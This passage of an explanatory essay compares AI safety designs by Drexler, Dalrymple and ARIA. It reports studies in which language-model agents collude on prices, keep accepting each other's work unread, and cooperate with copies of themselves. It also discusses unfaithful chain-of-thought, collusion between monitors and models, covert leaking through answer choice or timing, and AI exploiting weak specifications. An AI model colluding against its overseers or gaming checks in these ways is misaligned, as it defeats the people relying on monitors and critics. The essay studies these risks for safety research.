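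In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied several of the conditions on Drexler's list. Nearly all their sellers ran on the same open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times, with up to 1,000 rounds per run. The competitive price for two sellers was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.92.

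| Sellers | Price above $1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two that value future profit | 22% |
| Three that value future profit | 36% |
| Four that value future profit | 11% |
| Five that value future profit | 3% |
| Two that value only the current round | about 0% |
| One of each kind | 10% |
| Two, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One language model and one simple learning program | 2% to 8% |

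Much of this fits Drexler's argument. Sellers with no stake in later rounds did not collude, and hiding information removed about two thirds of the price rise. The effect of adding sellers is less clear. Three sellers charged more than two, but Keppo and colleagues compared every group with the competitive price for two sellers, and that price should fall as sellers join. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) puts the competitive price at $1.33 for four sellers in a very similar market. Keppo's four sellers charged about 23 percent above that price, as large an increase as with two sellers. This was still a smaller share of the possible increase, because the monopoly price is higher with four sellers.

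Using a smaller model for one seller made almost no difference. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so their difference in size gave each a role. Whether diversity hinders collusion seems to depend on the kind of diversity, though Drexler lists it as an obstacle.

Lee tested this further with the cheapest models from four companies. Each market had four firms, which all ran on the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each ran on a different one. Lee ran each of the eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run, and scored profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 100 (a perfect monopoly). Markets run entirely by Claude scored 79, and those run by Gemini scored 72. Mixing the two raised the score to 92. DeepSeek alone scored 24, and the GPT markets scored below zero because their prices drifted above what even a monopolist would charge.

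The mixed markets scored 31 on average and the unmixed ones 40, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) had also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. Lee's market with all four models scored only 2, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. The low score may also have more to do with GPT than with variety, since GPT unsettled nearly every market it joined.

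These sellers meet repeatedly, see one another's moves and profit from the same outcome. The AI critics Drexler proposes would do none of these things, so the games show what happens if developers ignore most of his advice. They also show that current models can collude without superintelligence or a secret channel.

### Checkers with a memory

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied a setup closer to a pair of critics, in which two agents each check a piece of Python code for bugs and then judge each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But the logs run to at least 2,000 characters and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything. The agents earn points for judging correctly whether their partner did the task right. Since the partner usually did, accepting usually earns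 points. New agents start by rejecting, but after some rounds many pairs accept each other's work unread.

Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models after the habit had formed, then restarted them with one thing changed. When he told the agents that the rewards had ended, both still accepted in 56 percent of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 97 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Replacing one agent did little to stop the collusion while the rewards continued. Even when the replacement was a different model, the pair resumed colluding within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

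Erasing both agents' memories after the rewards ended stopped the collusion completely in all three models. Erasing only part of the memory, such as the old messages, failed in eight of nine combinations. This is good evidence for Drexler's recommendation to start every task from a fixed state, and it suggests that keeping even a partial record is risky. The reset has to be routine, though, because when the rewards continued, DeepSeek pairs with freshly erased memories colluded in 79 percent of the next five rounds.

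"Collusion" may be too strong a word for what these agents did, because they were not trying to hide anything from the people in charge. They had found a sensible way around a rule they could not follow, and they kept using it for too long. When Cahyono let them send complete logs and planted faulty work, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

### Cooperation without a history

Erasing memory can't prevent the kind of cooperation that worries Yudkowsky, which needs no history. Consider the prisoner's dilemma again, in which two agents get 2 each if both help and 1 each if both hold back, while a lone helper gets 0. Suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability b, and will otherwise hold back. It then expects

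2b from helping, and 1 from holding back.

Helping is better whenever b is above one half, even if the two never communicate and never meet again. This reasoning treats one's own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Philosophers call it evidential decision theory, and many reject it because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a single round of this game. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, the newer models almost never helped. The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was, from 0 to 100 percent. Six models never helped at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always helped at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped most at 80 percent similarity and not at all at 100.

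This is the most direct support for Yudkowsky's mechanism, because it meets Drexler's conditions that decisions be single moves and that the players not communicate. But Gemini and Claude were not reasoning very carefully, since they cooperated even when the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more.

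Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which fits Dalrymple's view. If each of the others follows an agent's choice with probability b, independently, all n − 1 of them do so with probability

bⁿ⁻¹.

For b = 0.9, this is 90 percent with two players but only 39 percent with ten, so a conspiracy that one defector can ruin becomes fragile in a large group. But if b is 1, the result is 100 percent for any number of players, and b is nearly 1 for exact copies with the same instructions. Dalrymple's large ensemble therefore has to consist of systems that decide differently. Giving copies different roles and information may be enough, but nobody has shown that it is.

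### What a critic can read in a plan

Drexler also relies on being able to inspect the plans that pass between components. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two senses of this: legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. A plan to build a factory on a particular site may be legible and still leave out the real reason for choosing the site.

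Most of the evidence concerns the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working on a problem. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Critics will therefore probably see less of how a better planner reached its plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training could also make the text a less faithful account of the model's reasoning. If developers reward answers that look good, the model can learn to make its written reasoning look good too, because much the same network produces both.

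This matters less for Drexler, who needs only the final proposal to be clear. But when the planner and the executor are copies of one model, the planner can leave a lot unsaid. "Choose a suitable supplier" may look harmless to a person, but both copies would pick the same supplier. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on choices like this, where players succeed by picking the same option without communicating. Cahyono notes that models from the same family succeeded more often.

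For now, colluding agents can reveal their collusion openly in their reasoning. In Cahyono's game, a DeepSeek agent wrote in its private reasoning that the reward was no longer paid, but accepted the work anyway. An honest monitor could have caught this. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, and one threat to the last is collusion between the monitor and the model. So even when plans are readable, catching collusion still depends on having honest critics.

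### An experiment that could separate the three views

None of these studies tests the arrangement Drexler proposed, in which varied critics with no memory earn rewards for finding flaws in another system's plan. A direct test would give the components a reason to keep quiet about flaws. Researchers could train every planner and critic to favour a harmless outcome, such as contracts for one supplier, and then reward critics for exposing plans that favour this supplier without good cause.

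The researchers would also need to measure how often the same critics miss such plans when they have no stake in the supplier. If all the critics in a group miss 10 percent of the bad plans without the stake and 14 percent with it, shared blind spots account for the 10 percent and collusion for at most the other four points. Raising the reward until the critics start to report would show how strongly the hidden goal influences them. The test should cover groups of two to twenty critics, either copies of one model or models from different companies, and researchers should repeat it with each new generation of models.

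If Yudkowsky is right, the extra misses should increase as models become more capable, even in large mixed groups that can't communicate. On Dalrymple's view, they should increase in pairs but not in large, well-designed groups. Drexler would expect them to stay near zero wherever developers follow his conditions. If they did stay near zero for several generations of models, that would be good evidence for using AI critics at those levels of ability. It would not refute Yudkowsky, who already allows that weaker systems may fail to cooperate. A steady rise would be a strong reason to stop relying on critics before they became superintelligent.

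## Can safety in the physical world be specified and proved?

Dalrymple's verifier appeals to people who distrust AI critics because a program that checks proofs has no incentive to collude with the planner whose work it checks. But its verdict can be no more reliable than the world model and safety specification that people give it. Many readers of his plan doubted that people could write either one for something as complicated as a factory or a human body. Some also doubted that a computer could ever finish the proof.

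### Proofs about models

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the computer that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the computer's design had no internal bugs, but this did not show that its transistors would work or that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, removing every software bug would lower the chance of failure only from 50 to 40 percent. Dickson adds that nobody has a proof about the physical behaviour of any engineered system. He thinks somebody would have produced one if it were practical, because such proofs would be worth a great deal of money.

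Nora Ammann, who developed the guaranteed safe AI framework with Dalrymple and colleagues, answered Dickson and other critics with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be correct without being exact. It can be a "sound overapproximation", which allows for everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't.

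A simplified power grid shows how this works. Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target of 50 hertz. Every second, an AI controller halves the difference, while events that nobody has modelled, such as people switching on kettles, push the frequency up or down by at most 0.1 hertz. Then

|next x| ≤ 0.5 × |x| + 0.1.

If the difference starts at 0.2 hertz or less, it is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 hertz a second later. The same argument applies to every later second, so the frequency stays within 0.2 hertz of the target indefinitely. The engineers can establish this without knowing when anyone will make tea or simulating the future.

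The proof assumes that nothing pushes the frequency by more than 0.1 hertz, so it no longer applies if a power station fails and pushes the frequency by 0.3 hertz. The engineers could allow for pushes of up to 0.5 hertz, but then they could guarantee only that the frequency stays within 1 hertz of the target, which may be too loose to be useful.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, expects the approach to fail because of this problem. In a comment on Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that bounds on the real world can be both sound and informative. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

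Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if you believed the guarantee. This is less convincing, because the proof about the grid holds only while the pushes stay below 0.1 hertz, and a monitor can check whether they do. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests something stronger than a limit that holds under stated conditions.

### Viruses and DNA machines

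The two sides disagree most sharply about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A full-body simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. A map that Google scientists made of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

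Ammann replies that a guarantee requires much less than a prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it is enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This would require modelling only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but that is acceptable in a cautious test.

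Her reply deals with the 36 trillion cells, but simulating the patch is still difficult. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post, who has years of experience in quantum chemistry, wrote that simulating the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A sphere with a radius of 100 nanometres contains about four million such cubes. A coarser model would need far less computation, but somebody would have to prove how large its errors could be. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

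Steve Omohundro, who had proposed with Max Tegmark that DNA synthesis machines should carry safety proofs, offered a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He said they had never meant for the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This is much easier to prove because it concerns access to a machine, not the human body. However, the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and it could approve only sequences that somebody had already studied.

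Ammann also limits how capable the AI may be. She considers the approach suitable for systems that could help people cause large-scale harm, but not for systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. Such a system might use an effect that the model leaves out. The approach therefore does not cover the most extreme version of the superintelligence that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

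### Harm that is hard to define

Even a perfect model of the world would not settle what counts as harm. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context, and the chatbot's developers can't know where a user will post its answers. Ammann agrees that language is too open for this method, and instead recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and where small differences don't quickly grow into large ones, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The method is less suitable when the result depends on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out.

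For an AI that might hide something harmful in a useful answer, she proposes that the verifier prove the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 delivery schedules all met the specification, the AI's choice among them could convey ten bits, so designers would want to limit the number of acceptable answers.

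A commenter asked how anyone could set a similar limit on what an AI's messages might do to a person's mind, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if developers used AI only where they could prove such limits. Nobody estimated that share. Another reader worked out that the one-bit rule would require people to assume that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits, and then to use the AI no more than N times. The AI could also leak information through how long it took to reply.

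Dalrymple defended formal specifications on the grounds that societies have reduced harm by writing clearer laws. The precedent supports his view that people can agree on some firm limits without agreeing on everything they value. But laws also work because judges can interpret them and legislators can amend them when somebody finds a loophole. A verifier applies the text exactly as written, and a powerful planner may search for loopholes more thoroughly than any lawyer would. People could revise the specification after a small failure, but not after the kind of catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent.

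### The robot factory

The reviewer who doubted Dalrymple's estimate of the world model's cost also asked for concrete cases, such as a highly efficient robot factory designed by a superintelligent AI. The reviewer found it "quite implausible" that anyone could use this plan to build and run a provably safe factory of this kind, and thought AI would need to do at least this much to be useful.

Some of this looks feasible. Engineers can specify that a mechanical arm must stop when a person enters a marked area, and their model can include every path a person might walk. It is harder to show that the factory's computers have no exploitable flaw. Another commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw, and whether verified computers would cost about as much as ordinary ones. Somebody suggested that the verifier could instead reject any action that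 might exploit a flaw, which would be easier but could block a lot of useful work. The robots are the hardest part because they leave the factory for homes and warehouses, so proving that they will harm nobody requires a model of all those places too.

The amount of computing required depends on what the verifier has to examine. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Hatfield-Dodds says even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but says her approach doesn't require anyone to verify the language model. The model can instead propose a single action, or a controller small enough to check. This avoids the problem as long as a small controller can do the work, which is more likely for a grid than for a household robot.

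Several critics wanted to see a working example before arguing further. Kolly and Segerie's roadmap included a toy version of the video game *Super Mario* that used Dalrymple's mathematics of uncertainty, and then a model of an electricity grid. A reader who had studied that mathematics didn't know what the toy version was supposed to be, and reported that Vanessa Kosoy, who helped invent the mathematics, couldn't guess either. One of the post's two authors later named the lack of prototypes as the main reason not to recommend such plans to policymakers. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration that made him lose his bet against it. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the framework was less than a year old and its authors had not promised any large projects by then.

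### What happened to the test

ARIA's programme was supposed to provide the demonstration by beating existing methods in at least one field. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) called for a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's first call for application projects listed energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare as possible fields.

The best-documented early project is SAILS, which concerns the supply of medicines. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains. It built a library of mathematical models of their processes and identified the most promising uses for the technology, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is useful preparation, but ARIA does not report that the project has put a controller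 with a proven safety limit into operation.

The programme changed direction before any project reached that stage. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organization to train AI to write models and find proofs. Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled this part in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities he had meant to fund. After he told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and Dalrymple quickly agreed. The money went to the programme's tools for writing models and checking proofs.

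ARIA then let the existing application projects finish, but dropped a planned second round for physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. The programme had hoped to show a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from the public. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper that controls only one means of access offers much less protection.

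Ammann, by then the programme's director, gave the full reasoning in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (May 2026). She repeated that AI had advanced faster than expected, and added that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into. It is due to end in late 2027.

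These reasons are practical, and ARIA did not report that anyone had tried to model a grid or a supply chain and found it impossible. The reason for cancelling the machine-learning work even supports part of Dalrymple's theory, since he had always counted on AI to help write the models and proofs. The failure to reach an international agreement is a political problem that does not affect the plan's mathematics.

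Still, dropping the second round removed the programme's main test of whether the theory works outside software. The choice of cybersecurity is also slightly awkward for the programme's supporters, because critics already accepted that formal methods work there. Dalrymple explained that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and Ammann considered the need there urgent. Both are good reasons to start with software even if proofs about physical systems are possible, so the choice is only weak evidence that such proofs are impossible.

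Ammann does concede something to the critics in the new thesis, suggesting that scientific models of climate, epidemics or whole economies may have to be verified for "consistency" instead of correctness. A proof of consistency would show that a climate model doesn't contradict itself, but not that its forecasts are right, so it couldn't support a guarantee that a plan to stabilize the climate would be safe.

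### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

The case for cybersecurity rests on two earlier achievements. Researchers proved the correctness of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, then put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. Teams of professional attackers tried for a long time to break in but did not breach the components. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

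HACMS is good evidence that a proof about software can hold up against determined attackers. But the proofs covered only the software, not whether the helicopter would stay in the air, which is the same limit as in the Mars lander case. The method also took a lot of work, and Ammann notes that the effort has usually scaled poorly as systems get larger.

AI could remove much of this labour. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model took 30 hours to put the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A reader can confirm in a minute that the formal statement means this, and then doesn't need to read the very long proof. If AI can produce proofs on this scale in a day or two, finding proofs may no longer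 be the main obstacle to verifying software.

Specifications of useful systems are rarely so short or so easy to judge. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and the AI can prove it. To rule this out, the specification must also require the output to contain the same names as the input. Dalrymple says in ARIA's interview that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, since the proof must cover every case. This is true of the proof, but an AI rewarded for finding proofs could still learn to exploit a weak specification.

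As AI speeds up proofs, specification will become a larger share of the work. Suppose a component takes 200 days of work on the proof and 20 on the specification. If AI cuts the proof to 2 days, the specification goes from about 9 percent of the work to 91 percent. Ammann expects the same shift, writing that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore paying for tools that show people surprising consequences of the specifications they have written. AI will help to run these tools, and a proof checker cannot detect whether the AI has left out an important case, so Ammann lists the reliability of AI models as an open question for the programme.

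She also lists Dickson's question of how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them and not a slightly different one. In her 2025 reply she had suggested cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Those may be enough for a computer chip, but they are harder to apply to a factory whose parts wear out and get replaced.

Dalrymple's preferred first product was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Its developers might prove that no message reaches a grid's controls without a valid signature. That guarantee would protect physical systems from some attacks without requiring a model of the physical world. The firewall would not stop an authorized operator, or an authorized AI, from sending a signed command that causes a blackout.

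A call for teams to build such software, and for a team to attack it, closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA has yet to announce the winners, but it has opened another call that accepts applications at any time. The new teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner will try to break each verified system. If a system's proof is valid, a successful attack has to exploit something that the specification or the assumptions left out. Counting successful attacks would therefore give the first regular measure of the size of that gap, though only for software.

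### A demonstration that could settle it

A convincing test would need a physical system that a company can run in large numbers, such as home batteries that charge when electricity is cheap. Before the test, the developers would publish their world model, their specification and a limit on the chance of harm, perhaps one in ten thousand per battery per day. The AI controller would also have to save customers at least as much money as the existing one, because otherwise a controller that did nothing might pass. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post similarly pointed out that something useless could meet a requirement for safety alone.

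If n independent trials produce no failures, a standard rule puts the failure rate below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To support a limit of one failure per 10,000 battery-days, the developers would need about 30,000 battery-days without a failure, such as 300 batteries running for 100 days. Batteries in one town share the same weather and grid, so their failures would not be independent. The test should therefore cover several regions, and it should last at least a year.

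The developers should also record every time a battery or the grid does something the model had ruled out, even if no harm follows. Such events will be more common than accidents, and they would directly test whether the model is good enough. People who had no part in writing the specification could test it by looking for outcomes that satisfy it but that customers would never accept.

If the model were often wrong, or if its limits had to be so loose that the controller could do little, the critics would be right even about batteries. If the guarantee held and the controller saved money, Hatfield-Dodds would be wrong that useful bounds on physical systems are out of reach. The robot factory would remain in doubt, because its robots would move among people. The next trial could be in a warehouse where robots and people share the floor, with a model that allows for anything the people might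 do. If the robots had to stand still most of the time to stay within their proven limits, the method would be of little use even in a setting much simpler than the factory.

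## What survived the Future of Humanity Institute, and what was dropped

ARIA's programme is the best-funded project to grow out of the open agency proposals. When it began in mid-2024, Oxford had already closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where Drexler wrote his 2019 report.

### The closure

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, the institute blames "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

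Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its life, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, the institute was not short of money. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of this was never spent, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and then froze it. One of the institute's administrators invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but it gradually lost its lead researchers and most promising juniors because of the freeze.

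This is the institute's side, and Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased. He accepts some of the blame. He thinks the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take its messages. Oxford said little in public. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, remembers it as one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world. Neither Sandberg nor the farewell statement connects the closure with Drexler's research.

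People debating AI services lost a meeting place when the institute closed. Bostrom and Drexler worked there, and Robin Hanson was a research associate. Owen Cotton-Barratt led a programme that gave young researchers two years at the institute. Wei Dai and Gwern Branwen, two of Drexler's sharpest critics, attended a workshop there in 2016, though it was about cryptography.

The farewell statement lists Drexler's report among eight key papers on AI safety. Sandberg gives it one paragraph in a long history, calling it influential and saying that it "prefigured many of the later developments" in AI. Sandberg was a friendly judge, a colleague who had written a paper with Drexler. His claim fits the systems of cooperating agents that companies now build better than it fits the general models inside them.

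### Where the people went

Drexler joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2011. Its *Archived Papers* include his 2015 report on safe access to superintelligent problem-solving, the 2019 report, and a 2021 report on a language for intelligent machines. The proposed language would let AI systems keep knowledge outside their neural networks, where people could inspect and correct it.

Drexler posted his second design, the open agency model, in February 2023, more than a year before the institute closed. He listed his affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had started in 2017 as a programme within the institute and became its largest team. According to Sandberg, the centre left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

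Drexler describes himself in his biography as a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organization, where he studies the geopolitics of advanced AI. He is still an adviser to the Centre for the Governance of AI. He also currently studies structured transparency, which means arranging the flow of information so that people can check what they need to without seeing everything else. Researchers at the institute published on this in 2020, so it is another idea from the institute that people kept working on after it closed.

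Dalrymple's link with the institute is less well documented. By one 2023 account, he was there with Drexler when he published the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. His biography on ARIA's website doesn't list the institute among his earlier jobs, mentioning only that he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and was an engineer at Twitter. ARIA then backed his programme with £59 million, about four times Open Philanthropy's two major grants to the institute combined.

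Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, its technical specialist since before it began, succeeded him as director. She had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, an organization that brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists. ARIA said the teams building the tools would keep the same contracts and objectives. It has moved the programme from the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which suits the programme's newer emphasis on making society resilient.

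### Smaller projects

In 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues published a plan for a small version of Dalrymple's architecture. Dalrymple was one of the four contributors. The plan came from the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say in the goals of AI systems. It divided the work into nine projects that different teams could start at the same time, with ordinary institutional decisions as the first use.

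One example is a town whose residents help decide how to spend its money. Each option gives some amount f(i), zero or more, to every proposal i, subject to

Σ f(i) ≤ b,

where b is the total budget. A language model would turn an official's plain description of the decision into this form. The first "world model" would be no more than a group of experts writing down what they expected each choice to lead to. Residents would name what they cared about and set the weights with sliders.

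A program would then look for a compromise by Nash bargaining, a method from game theory that picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains, measured from what each person would get without an agreement. Dalrymple had already written code for two people, in which one of them, chosen at random, decides alone if they fail to agree. Suppose one resident cares only about a park and the other only about a library, and each values a share x of the budget at √x. If they fail to agree, a coin toss decides who gets the whole budget, so each can expect a value of 0.5. An equal split gives each √0.5, or about 0.71, and no other split has a larger product of gains.

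In one respect this is closer to Drexler's model than to Dalrymple's, because the system only advises people and its mistakes are small enough to learn from. Turan and colleagues also foresaw that the formal work in the full architecture might slow a company down, and that some major laboratories would probably refuse the delay unless all of them committed.

The designers of the Gaia Network thought even this plan required too much formal work at the start. Instead of a single world model, they proposed a network of local models, each describing one thing, such as a farm. People would use whichever model predicted best. In 2023 they tried a prototype called Fangorn, which assessed the health of the land in farming and conservation projects in Colombia, but they lacked the money to turn it into a product. They had been working on the design since 2018, four years before Dalrymple's post, so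 Gaia is an older project that later aligned itself with his work, not a true offshoot. Atlas Computing has a more direct connection. Its founder, Evan Miyazono, reviewed the AI Objectives Institute's plan, and the organization works on tools for formal specification.

Part of this work continues at ARIA. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann still wants tools that help people state their goals, and bargaining methods for combining the preferences of different groups.

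### What each design kept

The table follows nine ideas through four designs. The column on guaranteed safe AI combines the 2024 paper with Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA.

| Idea | 2019 report | Open agency | Guaranteed safe AI | ARIA's 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized services | Central | Optional; one model can fill every role | Optional; copies of one general model can do different jobs | Large fleets of AI agents |
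| Bounded tasks | Central | Central, with budgets and schedules | Optional; the specification sets the limits | No general rule |
| Separate roles | Central, with limits on what each part knows | Central | Modelling, training and checking are separate | Producing and checking are separate |
| Competing proposals | Yes, with critics | Central | Optional; one policy that passes is enough | Agents look for proofs in parallel |
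| Human choice | Leaders keep strategic decisions | People choose among plans | People approve the model, the specification and deployment | People steer the work and audit specifications |
| Untrusted generator, trusted checker | In part; several critics do the checking | In part; critics and people do the checking | Central; a program checks proofs | Central; a small program checks proofs |
| Formal world model | No | No | Central | Kept, but software comes first |
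| Late arrival of agents | Forecast | Dropped | Not part of the argument | Overtaken; agents already do the work |
| Defensive head start | Prepare before hostile agents exist | Still needed, but hard to coordinate | Defend against rogue AIs under an international agreement | Build resilience while attackers also improve |

The two most distinctive ideas in the 2019 report were that AI would take the form of specialized services and that agents would arrive late. Neither survived. Drexler himself dropped the first when he let one model fill every role. The second conflicts with Ammann's starting observation that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than teams of people once did in months.

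The trusted checker became much more important. Ammann's standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles down, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Suppose a controller halves the error x in a power grid's frequency every second, and let V(x) = x². After one second the value is

V(x/2) = x²/4,

which is smaller than before unless the error is already zero. The error therefore shrinks toward zero, and nobody has to simulate the grid to know it. For a complicated system nobody could write such a function by hand, but an AI can train a neural network to serve as one, and checking it is far cheaper than finding it. A critic in Drexler's design needs the ability to spot a flaw and an incentive to report it, while a proof checker needs only to test whether the inequality holds.

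With such a checker, ARIA can do without many of Drexler's precautions against collusion. He wanted to limit what AI systems tell one another and to start every task from the same fixed state. Ammann wants nearly the opposite, a shared store of work where agents can build on one another's successes and look up failed attempts. Sharing theorems this way seems safe, because the store would accept only those with valid proofs. Sharing specifications, which AI agents will help write, is less safe. If the agents that draft a specification and the agents that build the system share a blind spot or a hidden aim, the proof can still succeed.

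Human choice survived but moved to an earlier stage. In an open agency, people choose among finished plans, whereas Ammann hopes that AI will be able to work in areas that now require human oversight "at every step" while people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. This partly answers Gwern's argument about slow human reviewers, since one decision about a specification can cover many actions, but it also makes each decision more important. Ammann also worries that people could lose their ordinary means of controlling institutions that adopt the new tools, much as Drexler's readers worried that an agency might drift.

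The idea of a defensive head start changed most. In 2019 Drexler imagined a period of "unopposed preparation", and in the open agency post he still wanted people to deploy systems that would together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. In his first thesis, Dalrymple hoped that AI with safety guarantees could provide an adequate defence in less than 15 years. Companies and countries would have to accept limits on AI until then, and he thought they might if the restricted systems yielded more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted ones. Ammann no longer counts on such an agreement arriving in time. She cites AI's growing ability to attack computers as a reason to hurry, so ARIA is preparing defences against opponents who already have capable AI. At least in cybersecurity, this is close to Dai's prediction that dangerous services would arrive before protective ones.

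### Inheritance and convergence

Dalrymple drew most clearly on Drexler in his reasoning about collusion. He argued, in a similar way, that the search hints AI systems give his verifier would be a very poor channel for coordinating a plot.

Dalrymple got the formal part of his plan from sources other than Drexler. He once criticized Stuart Russell, arguing that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, but later came to share Russell's view that people could make good enough models. In his first thesis, he traces proof certificates to research on certifying algorithms, which supply enough evidence with each answer for a very simple program to check it. Neither of ARIA's theses lists anything by Drexler in its references. The 17 works that Ammann recommends include 2009 papers on seL4 and on a verified compiler, published ten years before Drexler's report.

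*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has several co-authors from the same tradition. Alessandro Abate, for example, had already published a method for training neural networks to act as Lyapunov functions. There were also personal links with the institute. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows co-author Joar Skalse at an AI safety discussion there in January 2018. But the formal methods existed before CAIS, and researchers who wanted to apply them to AI could probably have reached much the same framework without it.

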